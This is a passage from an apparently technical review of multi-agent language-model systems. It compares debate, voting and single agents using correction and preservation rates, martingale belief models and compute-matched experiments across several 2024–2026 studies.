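A smaller replication on 835 problems used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for the agents. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88.1% against 72.2%), and discussion again had much higher uptake (74.2% against 9.2%) and repair (17.4% against 0.9%). But this time the pipeline had the higher final accuracy, 65.6% against 58.7%, so high uptake is not enough to make a team accurate. Discussion also scored below a single agent with retries (60.5%) and used about 130 model calls per problem, compared with the pipeline's 23.

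Yang and colleagues are cautious about causal claims because their pipeline and discussion setups differ in what the agents can see, how many rounds they have and who must approve an answer. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of uptake, or show whether the executor overlooked the advice or read it and trusted its own reasoning more.

### Correction and preservation

*Beyond Final Accuracy* measures whether agents accept good advice and whether they also accept bad advice, using an audit called Independent-Communicate-Revise. Three copies of a model answer each question separately, and the test harness saves their answers and reasoning to reuse with every kind of message. It then forms every possible pair of a sender and a receiver. The receiver sees the question, its own earlier work and a message from the sender, and revises its answer once.

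The correction rate is how often a receiver with a wrong answer switches to the right one after a message from a sender whose answer was right. The preservation rate is how often a receiver with a right answer keeps it after a message from a sender whose answer was wrong. A receiver that always copies the sender's answer has a correction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%. A receiver that never changes its answer has a correction rate of 0% and a preservation rate of 100%.

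Accuracy after revision also depends on how often each situation arises. Let s, r, n and b be the shares of pairs in which only the sender, only the receiver, neither agent or both agents started with the right answer. Then

accuracy after revision = s × C + r × P + n × Q + b × K

C is the correction rate and P is the preservation rate. Q is the share of receivers that become right when neither agent was right at first, and K is the share that stay right when both agents were right at first.

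Suppose both agents start right in 50 of 100 pairs and both start wrong in 20, with K at 100% and Q at 0%. A long message corrects 80% and preserves 40%, while a short one corrects 40% and preserves 80%. The table uses these invented figures and varies which agent starts right in the other 30 pairs.

| Only the sender right | Only the receiver right | Accuracy before revision | After the long message | After the short message |
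|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| 25 | 5 | 55% | 72% | 64% |
| 5 | 25 | 75% | 64% | 72% |

In the top row, for instance, the long, persuasive message gives 15 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.4 + 50 = 68 right answers. The short one gives the same total, though it corrects half as many errors. The long message is better when the sender is the stronger agent, but when the receiver is stronger, both messages do harm and the long one does more. So a team could gain from sending full arguments to its weaker members and only brief answers to its stronger ones, provided it knows which are which.

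### How much should a message contain?

The audit found a trade of this kind with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared messages containing the sender's full written reasoning with messages containing only its answer. In a control condition, the receiver could revise its answer but got no message. Without this control, an improvement from thinking again would look like a benefit of communication.

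Each cell gives the correction rate followed by the preservation rate.

| Benchmark | No message | Answer only | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 6.9% / 98.3% | 38.8% / 80.2% | 80.2% / 42.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 8.2% / 92.9% | 38.8% / 63.3% | 80.6% / 34.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.0% / 92.4% | 39.1% / 70.7% | 51.1% / 52.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 14.0% / 96.5% | 56.1% / 63.2% | 74.6% / 47.4% |

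On MedQA, sending full reasoning instead of the answer alone doubled the correction rate but roughly halved the preservation rate. When the sender was wrong, its argument led the receiver to abandon a right answer in 57.8% of cases. A larger, 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. With full reasoning, its correction rate rose from 31.5% to 77.2% and its preservation rate fell from 85.9% to 46.7%.

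The average of the two rates shows whether the receiver can tell good messages from bad ones. A receiver that always copies the answer it is sent and one that never changes its own answer both average 50%. On MedQA, the average was 61.2% when the message included full reasoning and 59.5% when it gave only the answer, a difference well within the margin of error. Full reasoning made the receiver change its answer more often, but did not clearly make it better at choosing when to change.

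Sending only the answer may not have made the receiver more discerning either. If the harness sent the full reasoning in a random 32% of cases and nothing in the rest, the preservation rate on MedQA would be the same as with the answer alone, and the correction rate would be 30.6%. The correction rate with the answer alone was 38.8%, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

The small net gain on MedQA hides many changes in both directions. The counts cover the 720 pairs from questions that at least one of the three agents got wrong. Only the sender was right in 116 pairs, only the receiver in 116, both in 52 and neither in 436, so receivers were right in 168 pairs before revision. After revision, they were right in 185 pairs with no message (the control) and 196 with full reasoning. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no communication. Compared with the control,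 full reasoning produced 86 additional right answers and 75 additional wrong ones, for a net gain of 11.

Different instructions shifted the balance between preservation and correction without clearly improving their average. In one version, the receiver had to check each claim in the message against the question, then check its own reasoning in the same way. On MedQA with full reasoning, preservation rose from 42.2% to 67.2% while correction fell from 80.2% to 56.9%. Their average rose by 0.9 points, again within the margin of error.

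The trade-off may be weaker for programming. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, full reasoning raised the correction rate from 57.1% with no message to 75.0%, and preservation stayed at 92.9%. Each rate is based on only 28 cases. If the result holds up, it may be because a receiver can trace a proposed program through an example, while a medical argument is harder to check from the question alone.

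### When neither agent starts right

When both agents had started wrong, receivers almost never found the right answer. Across the four benchmarks in the table, they recovered in 0.3% to 1.4% of such cases when they saw the other agent's full reasoning, and in 1.5% to 2.5% when they received no message. On MedQA, they recovered in 2 of 436 cases with full reasoning and 11 without a message. Seeing another agent's wrong solution seems, if anything, to have made receivers less likely to come up with new ideas.

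In this experiment, communication mostly spread right answers that an agent already had. Du and colleagues found debates that reached a right answer no agent had started with, but they used a different model and let the agents exchange answers repeatedly. The audit allowed only one message and one revision, and its messages were independent solutions rather than critiques of the receiver's work. A critique that points to a particular faulty step might do better.

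### Where do new right answers come from?

External feedback can supply information that no agent has. Yang and colleagues studied such feedback in *Beyond Division of Labor*, which compares teams with and without roles. In the team with roles, the reviewer limited this feedback by withholding approval, as described earlier.

In the same study, the team without roles had a recovery rate of 60.9% with gemma-4, which fell to 5.1% when the harness hid the evaluator's verdicts and hints. In 84.5% of its failed runs, the team kept the same answer throughout, although three agents reviewed that answer in up to six cycles.

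The feedback was unusually helpful because the evaluator could see the correct solution when it wrote its hints. At most 2.3% of its failing verdicts contained the answer word for word, but the researchers did not check whether others gave away part of it. The experiment also changed the verdict and the hint together, so it does not show how much the word "wrong" alone would have helped.

With gemma-4, 53% of the reviewer's refusals on problems that the team first got wrong came before the first submission, when the team had no feedback. Many of these refusals were probably justified, because the answer under review was often wrong. But a correct refusal sent the work back to the same agents with no new information, whereas they would have received a hint if they had submitted the wrong answer. When external checks are reliable and easy to run, a reviewer that correctly rejects an answer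 can therefore make the team less likely to fix it.

Yang and colleagues also asked whether teams with roles made worse use of the feedback they did receive. They cut short the runs of the team without roles so that both teams had the same number of verdicts on each problem. Across five combinations of model and benchmark, the recovery rate was then only 0.9 points higher for the team with roles (95% interval −1.4 to +3.3).

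This comparison is biased towards a tie. If the team with roles received only one verdict and it was a rejection, the shortened run also ended with a rejection, and neither team could recover. This happened on 507 of the 998 problems. On the other 491, the team with roles led by 1.8 points, with an interval from −2.9 to +6.5. The harness had also graded some answers from the wrong point in the run. Correcting this gave the team with roles a small but statistically significant lead of 2.9 points across all 998 problems. So there is no sign that its agents were worse at using a verdict.

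Another version divided the labour more strictly. The harness accepted only messages in a fixed format for each role. The planner's format had no field for an answer, and when the reviewer accepted the executor's answer, the harness submitted it unchanged. Llama 3.3's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, as its reviewer approved far more answers. However, between 8% and 17% of runs, depending on the model, never finished because the agents kept producing messages in the wrong format. Final accuracy did not improve significantly for any of the three models.

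### Which step should a designer fix?

All three studies suggest that a team's results depend on how it handles information as well as on the information's quality. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, the weak point was the step from advice to revision. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, the weak point was the reviewer's control over submission, which limited how many verdicts and hints the team received. These two papers share a lead author, a benchmark and an evaluator model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

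In the *Beyond Final Accuracy* audit, discussion changed 93.5% of wrong answers after an objection, but it also changed 64.8% of right answers after a false alarm. The pipeline changed 33.6% of wrong answers and 19.9% of right ones. This is another reason not to aim for uptake alone, since the more responsive agents also followed more bad advice. A later section examines this danger in groups that share their critiques. *Beyond Division of Labor* could not measure this harm because its evaluator ended each run as soon as the team submitted a right answer.

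It is still unclear why agents do not use valid critiques. The executor may give little weight to advice from another role, or the advice may be too vague or mistaken to use. To separate these explanations, researchers could save one wrong answer and several critiques of it, some that correctly diagnose the error and others that only say the answer is wrong. They could then vary where each critique appears in the solver's context and whether the solver has to respond to it. Pairing right answers with false critiques would show how much harm each arrangement does. The audit's method of saving earlier work would suit this experiment, but its messages have so far come from the sender's own attempt at the problem, not from a critique of the receiver's attempt.

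## Does exchanging answers and critiques beat a vote?

A debate among agents usually ends in a vote on their final answers, so any gain over a single agent may come from the exchange or just from having several answers to count. These two effects can be separated by comparing the final vote with a vote on the agents' first answers, given before any agent has read another's work.

### Debate against a vote on the first answers

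In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting, using teams of five agents on seven benchmarks. In the main version of debate, every agent read all the latest answers before revising its own. The table gives average accuracy.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
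| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate became less accurate as the rounds went on and never matched the vote, even though two rounds of debate use 15 answers and the vote uses five. Choi and colleagues also tried letting each agent read only some of the other agents' answers, and having a central agent combine the answers. Neither method matched the vote's average accuracy.

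The results for two-round debate on each task are less one-sided.

| Benchmark | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.0% | 99.0% | 82.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.7% | 94.0% | 79.3% | 87.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 80.5% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| MMLU formal logic | 55.6% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
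| CommonsenseQA | 85.7% | 83.0% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two replies) | 49.7% | 48.7% | 52.3% | 49.7% |

With Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from the two mathematics tasks. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote was still ahead on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. Many of the gaps are tiny. On the formal logic test, the gap with Qwen is two questions out of 126. Scores near 50% on HH-RLHF are no better than guessing.

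Earlier results were more favourable to debate partly because of how a program found the final answer in an agent's text. Choi and colleagues told every agent to finish with its answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K with Qwen, the vote then scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. When they used the answer-finding method of Du and colleagues instead, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. The older method missed many correct answers, and more of them in the first round than after a debate.

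The vote still did about as well as debate in smaller tests on stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, it scored 94.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% for the best debate, and the two tied on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and one round of debate were within one point of each other on each of four benchmarks. Choi and colleagues also tested mixed teams, in which the agents were the same Qwen model with different role prompts, such as "Doctor" and "Programmer". With these teams, the vote scored 93.7% on GSM8K, compared with 89.0% for the best debate, but debate did better on the medical questions, scoring 84.2% to the vote's 82.4%.

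### Why exchange may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with 60% probability. Each time the agent reads an answer, it adds one to that answer's count.

Let a be the agent's counts for the right answer and b its counts for all the others. It reads n answers, each of which is right with probability q on average. It can expect n × q of them to be right, so

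expected new belief = (a + n × q) / (a + b + n)

Suppose the peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, so that q equals the agent's current belief, p = a/(a + b). Then a = p × (a + b), and the numerator becomes p × (a + b + n). Dividing by the denominator, a + b + n, leaves p, so the expected new belief equals the current one. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

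An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer. If each of its five peers has a 60% chance of being right, the agent can expect three right answers and two wrong ones, which would bring its counts to 6 and 4 and leave its belief at 60%. In any one debate, five right answers would raise its belief to 80% and five wrong ones would lower it to 30%, but the average over all cases stays at 60%.

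Voting does better on such a question. If five independent agents are each right with probability 60%, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68.3%

A team can also vote after debating, but in this model the debate makes the vote slightly less accurate. Suppose the five agents start with counts of 3 and 2, all read the same five first answers (their own included), update, answer again and vote. The vote is then right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but several wrong first answers now mislead all five at once, so their errors cancel out less.

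Choi and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct vote approaches 100% as the team grows, provided the right answer is the one the agents are most likely to give. If they're more likely to give a particular wrong answer, a large team will tend to choose that answer instead. On a question with two options where each agent is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of five agents is right only 16.3% of the time.

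### Does the model fit real debates?

The martingale result depends on peers being, on average, as good as the agent. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Otherwise, an agent improves on average if its peers are stronger and gets worse if they are weaker. If the five peers in the example were right 80% of the time, the agent's expected belief would rise to 70%. Choi and colleagues show that a mixed team's overall belief is still not expected to change if every agent reads all the others and all start with the same total number of counts.

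To test the prediction, they ran the next round of a debate on formal logic questions five times from the same starting point. Average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the predicted zero. They also tracked average accuracy over five rounds and described it as essentially flat. This fits Qwen's results on four of the seven tasks, but its accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

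The tracked figures also seem to begin after the first exchange, where the largest change occurred. Single Qwen agents scored 81.4% on arithmetic, but the first tracked value is 54.0%. Reading other answers apparently lowered accuracy sharply on this task, which the model doesn't predict. One possible cause is that the limit of 512 tokens per reply cut off some revisions before the final answer.

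The model's biggest omission is the content of the messages. Its agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, so a complete proof has the same effect as a lucky guess. If real agents can tell a good argument from a bad one, right answers should have more influence than wrong ones, and belief in the right answer should tend to rise.

To measure how much debate could improve, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to keep each agent's correct answer in place for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%. They also tried methods that use the majority answer instead of the answer key, for example by having an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority. The best versions raised two-round debate to about 76.3%, just below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

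### When the content of an answer counts

An earlier theory does give content a role. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), treat each message as evidence about a hidden "concept", roughly the right way to understand the question. With two possible readings of a question, their formula amounts to this:

new odds of the right reading = old odds × (likelihood ratio of message 1) × (likelihood ratio of message 2) × …

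A message's likelihood ratio is its probability under the right reading divided by its probability under the wrong one. Suppose an agent gives the right reading a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. One peer sends a worked solution that is six times as likely under the right reading. Two other peers send bare wrong answers, each twice as likely under the wrong reading. Multiplying the agent's odds by the three ratios gives 2/3 × 6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1, so its confidence in the right reading rises to 50% even though most of its peers were wrong.

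Enough wrong answers can still outweigh a good argument. With ten bare wrong answers instead of two, the agent's belief in the right reading falls below 0.4%. The formula counts every message as separate evidence, even if the senders are copies of one model making the same mistake. Estornell and Liu prove that as identical agents are added, the reading they favour eventually stops changing from round to round, and that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

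They tried to counter this with three changes to the messages between rounds: keeping a varied subset, keeping those most relevant to the question, and having a model list the errors in each message, refute them and write a corrected version. In teams of six GPT-3.5 agents, the three changes together raised accuracy from 74% with plain debate to 79% on high-school MMLU questions, and from 88% to 93% on arithmetic. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. The main results compare the method only with plain debate and a single model, so they don't show whether it beats a vote.

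In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) built on this theory and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the martingale result. Their first theorem is that if at least one of the messages agents have just read fits the right reading better than any other reading, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than if none does. Their second theorem is that debate beats a vote on the first answers, assuming that the first round contains such a message.

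The first theorem can be true even when debate does harm. In the counting example, an agent's chance of answering correctly drops from 60% to 40% if it reads one right answer and four wrong ones, and to 30% if it reads five wrong ones. The right answer helps compared with having none, but the agent still ends up less accurate than before it read anything. The martingale result averages over every set of answers the agent might read, so it can hold alongside the first theorem.

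The first theorem is also too strong as stated, because it doesn't account for how misleading the other messages are. By the formula above, one right message that doubles the odds and four wrong ones that each divide them by four would cut the odds to 1/128 of their original value. Five weak wrong messages that each cut the odds by a fifth would leave them at about a third of their original value, so the set containing a right answer would be much worse to read.

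Hu and colleagues tested debate on tasks where models act as judges, such as deciding which of two answers is better. Teams of seven agents debated for up to ten rounds. Debate beat the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained on all six benchmarks, by up to 4.1 points, but many of the study's differences are within the margin of error.

The largest difference favored the vote. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with the vote and 74.0% with debate. Questions that no agent answered correctly at first can't explain this, since a vote gets those wrong too. Some agents must have abandoned correct answers during debate, so the second theorem's assumptions evidently don't describe that team. The agents also soon agreed with each other. On one benchmark, usually either all seven were right after two rounds or none was.

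### Adding confidence and variety

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the counting model but let an answer add more or less than one count, depending on its sender's confidence. They prove that an agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right.

If three of the five peers are right, the agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one reaches a 60% belief in the right answer when all peers have equal weight. If the right answers carry a weight of 1.2 and the wrong ones 0.8, that belief becomes (3 + 3.6)/(5 + 5.2), or 64.7%. If the wrong answers are the confident ones and the weights are reversed, it is only 55.1%. The benefit of weighting by confidence therefore depends on calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches accuracy. Language models are often confident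 when they're wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to report calibrated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to consider their peers' scores.

They also varied the starting answers by sampling ten and picking five that included as many different ones as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. Their proof that this helps assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises, which is most of what they need to prove. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the right answer and the other three give three different wrong ones. The chosen five then include all three wrong answers and only two right ones, so the share of right answers drops from 70% to 40%.

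The table averages their scores over six benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Variety alone gave a small average gain over the vote, but it scored lower on the full MMLU test with both models, at 74.3% against 76.4% with Qwen and 68.7% against 71.1% with Llama. It also used ten first answers. Natural differences in the variety of starting answers accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in how much debate helped.

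The gains from confidence are larger, but the vote in the table appears to come from untrained models, so training may have improved the agents in ways that would also have helped a vote. The last row is a better comparison because those agents had similar training. The confidence reward added 2.0 points over that row with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama.

### Training agents to judge what they read

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added a different term to the counting model. After reading its peers, an agent makes a "private critique" of what it has read and adds some counts of its own. Let m be the number of counts the critique adds, and let δ be the expected number that go to the right answer minus m × p, the number that would go there if the critique merely repeated the agent's current belief p. If the peers are on average as good as the agent, then

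expected new belief = p + δ / (old counts + m + counts from peers)

Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds two counts from its critique and five from its peers. If the critique puts 1.8 of its two counts on the right answer, δ is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the expected belief in that answer rises from 60% to 60% + 0.6/12, or 65%. The expected belief stays at 60% if δ is zero, as in the martingale, and debate lowers it if δ is negative.

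The formula also suggests why long debates stop helping. The agent's counts pile up, so the same δ has less effect each time: 5.0 points in the first round, 3.2 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Meanwhile the agents' answers grow more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues measure this with an effective team size,

effective size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

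The theorem describes what a good critique would do, but experiments are needed to show whether training can produce one. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with known answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to a problem, and the harness picked two, typically one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then read both and answered again, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers at both stages. The comparison models were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

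The table gives averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems, for five agents and one exchange.

| Model | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: after exchange | Self-debate training: vote | Self-debate training: after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

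This is stronger evidence for exchange than the confidence results, because the vote comes from the same trained agents. For Qwen3-8B, the effect of the exchange went from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.9. Extra training time doesn't seem to explain the change, because a Qwen3-4B model that used fewer training resources than its ordinary counterpart still gained 4.0 points from the exchange.

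However, the average gives equal weight to MATH500, which has 500 problems, and to three sets with only 30 or 40 each. On MATH500, the exchange raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.2 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 1.1. If every problem counts equally, Qwen3-8B's average gain falls from 4.9 points to about 1.3. The skill also transferred poorly to four benchmarks outside mathematics, where the exchange improved on the vote by an average of 0.2 points.

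Even here, a vote over more answers may match or beat debate. Liu and colleagues took 32 separate answers per problem from the trained Qwen3-8B, and the vote over them scored higher than the five-agent debate on all three small sets. This comparison is rough, because the debate used ten answers per problem and the two tests had slightly different set-ups.

### Debating only when unsure

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the theory of Choi and colleagues with that of Hu and colleagues, and conclude that the two theories describe different situations. Exchange among equals changes nothing on average, but it helps if an agent has a right answer that the others can recognise. Their method is therefore meant to use debate only where it is likely to help.

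In the LASE system, a leader agent first answers alone. The harness estimates its confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its final answer, and accepts the answer if confidence is high enough. Otherwise, one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence is still too low, another peer offers support, and then possibly an "expert" does. The process stops as soon as the leader's answer passes the confidence test.

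The test is informative but far from perfect, since wrong answers with high token probabilities get no review. On MATH-500, answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers with a token below 0.50.

Yoa and colleagues prove a lower bound on the benefit:

gain over the leader alone ≥ share of unsure cases × chance that a peer has a right answer × improvement when it does

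If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, a peer is right on half of those, and a right peer raises the leader's accuracy by 20 points, the leader's overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. This bound assumes that the leader does no worse on average when no peer is right, which excludes the harm shown by low preservation rates. The paper also shows that the martingale theorem doesn't apply to a leader with unequal peers, but this alone doesn't mean the leader's beliefs improve.

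Two of the results show how much the value of ordinary debate can vary. The vote used seven answers, and the debate had three agents and two rounds.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | Tokens per problem | GPT-4.1-mini, hardest MATH problems | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 | 79.8% | 1,600 |
| Vote | 86.4% | 5,200 | 84.7% | 11,700 |
| Debate | 74.8% | 11,800 | 86.4% | 29,100 |
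| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 | 86.6% | 2,600 |

Debate did worse than a single agent in the first case and better than the vote in the second. LASE scored slightly higher than the vote in both and used less than a quarter of the tokens. The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gain in accuracy, since 0.8 points on MATH-500 is four problems. The grading may also be faulty, because GPT-4.1-mini scored only 73.0% on MATH-500, which includes many easier problems.

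LASE can also be combined with voting. With Gemini on MATH-500, five separate LASE runs followed by a vote on their answers scored 88.0%, using 5,400 tokens per problem. The ordinary vote used 5,200 tokens and scored 86.4%, which is eight fewer problems solved out of 500.

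## Does a team beat one agent given the same compute?

A team can beat one agent on an equal budget if the task overloads one agent's context, or if the team has information that the single agent lacks. Otherwise one agent usually does about as well. Many reported gains come from unequal budgets. For example, Multi-Agent Reflexion made about three times as many model calls as Reflexion, and the pipeline that Yang and colleagues tested on Omni-MATH used eight times as many tokens as an agent that simply retried.

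### What should a fair comparison hold equal?

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources to record for both the team and the single agent: thinking tokens (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), all tokens read and written, money, time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. No experiment can equalise all six, so researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results. They can credit a gain to teamwork only if the single agent had at least as much of each matched resource as the team. They can rule out a gain if a single agent did at least as well as the team without using more of those resources.

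The number of tokens read matters because agents in a debate read one another's answers. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the other agents' latest answers. The debate then uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call (prompt plus answer). If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is ½, and three agents debating for two rounds use the tokens of 6 + 3 = 9 separate answers.

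Suppose a single answer to a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, and a debate that uses as many tokens as nine answers is right 70% of the time. A majority vote over nine independent answers would be right 73.3% of the time. Answers from one model share errors, so the vote would gain less in practice, but it is still the right comparison for the debate.

Extra attempts with a verifier can have an even larger effect. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a perfect test stops the loop at the first success, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 93.6% of the time, even if the critiques between them are useless. A fair single-agent baseline therefore needs the same test and the same number of attempts.

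### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents compute from that context. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality is

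I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages computed from a context can't carry more information about the answer than the context does. Suppose a context identifies which of four equally likely parts is faulty, but an agent's summary of it only narrows the fault to two. The context carries two bits of information about the fault and the summary carries one. An agent that reasons perfectly would always identify the faulty part from the context, but only half the time from the summary.

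The next step is about error rates. A reader who has C could write the same messages as the team and then apply the team's own rule for choosing an answer, which would match the team's error rate. The best possible use of C is at least as good as this, so

lowest possible error from C ≤ lowest possible error from M

This conclusion assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has and uses it perfectly, because the inequality compares the best possible readers. Real models are not perfect readers. For example, writing out its reasoning often improves a model's answer, even though the reasoning adds no information that the context lacked, because the model needs the computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that, for the same reason, the inequality can't settle whether debate or voting wins at equal tokens, so experiments are needed.

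Tran and Kiela relax the second assumption by supposing that the single agent effectively works from a degraded version of the context C. The degraded context and the team's messages can each carry at most as much information as C, but either may carry more than the other. A team could therefore beat a single agent that uses a long or confusing context badly enough.

### One agent against several kinds of team

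Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of multi-hop questions, which require connecting several facts. A single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens, while the agents in a team had to share the same budget. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps and each agent passed its result to the next. In the debate, two agents answered and then criticised each other, and a further model call chose the final answer. In the ensemble, a judge picked from separate answers.

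The table averages accuracy over the four models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking-token budget | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

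No system could reason usefully within 100 tokens. At every larger budget, a single agent had the highest average score, although its lead over debate fell to less than a point. The sequential team stayed about 4 points behind the single agent, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi regards it as closer to one agent refining its own work than to a real team. If so, debate is the more relevant comparison, and the evidence against teams is weaker.

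The effect of debate also differs greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, a single agent scored 41.9% with both the DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while debate scored 35.7% with the DeepSeek model and 47.0% with Gemini. Tran and Kiela treat systems as tied when their confidence intervals overlap, but intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a difference, so they may be counting some real gains from debate as ties.

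The budgets were upper limits, and the systems did not use them equally. On MuSiQue with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 250 thinking tokens per question as a single agent and roughly 520 as a sequential team. The team still answered fewer of the 1,175 questions correctly, 337 against the single agent's 389. It seems to have lost some correct answers when passing work between agents. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single agent was right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right.

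Tran and Kiela tested the effect of a degraded context by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. One agent did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the team did better at 70%. This reversal did not occur when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences. If both systems read the same corrupted text, as the description suggests, the team had no extra information and must have used the text better. Masking or replacing 70% of the tokens is far from ordinary use, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible but not when it would happen in practice.

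### Long contexts and lossy handovers

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, estimate where the reversal should occur in long tasks. A single agent's context grows with every step, which makes later steps less reliable. A team can give each step to a fresh agent with a short summary, but each handover may lose information. The model measures reliability by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so that the losses from separate steps add up. If log-loss rises in a straight line with the length of the context, then

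team's advantage in log-loss = (L − 1) × (½ × λ × k × L − λ × s − h)

L is the number of steps, k the tokens that each step adds, s the length of a summary, λ the rise in log-loss per token of context, and h the loss from one handover. The team wins when the second bracket is positive, which means that

L > 2 × (h + λ × s) / (λ × k)

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that keeps a running balance for a list of transactions. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, and each summary is 300 tokens long. With λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so the team is better than one agent only when there are 22 or more transactions. With their other settings, the chance of completing every step correctly is as follows.

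| Transactions | One agent | Fresh agent for each transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% |

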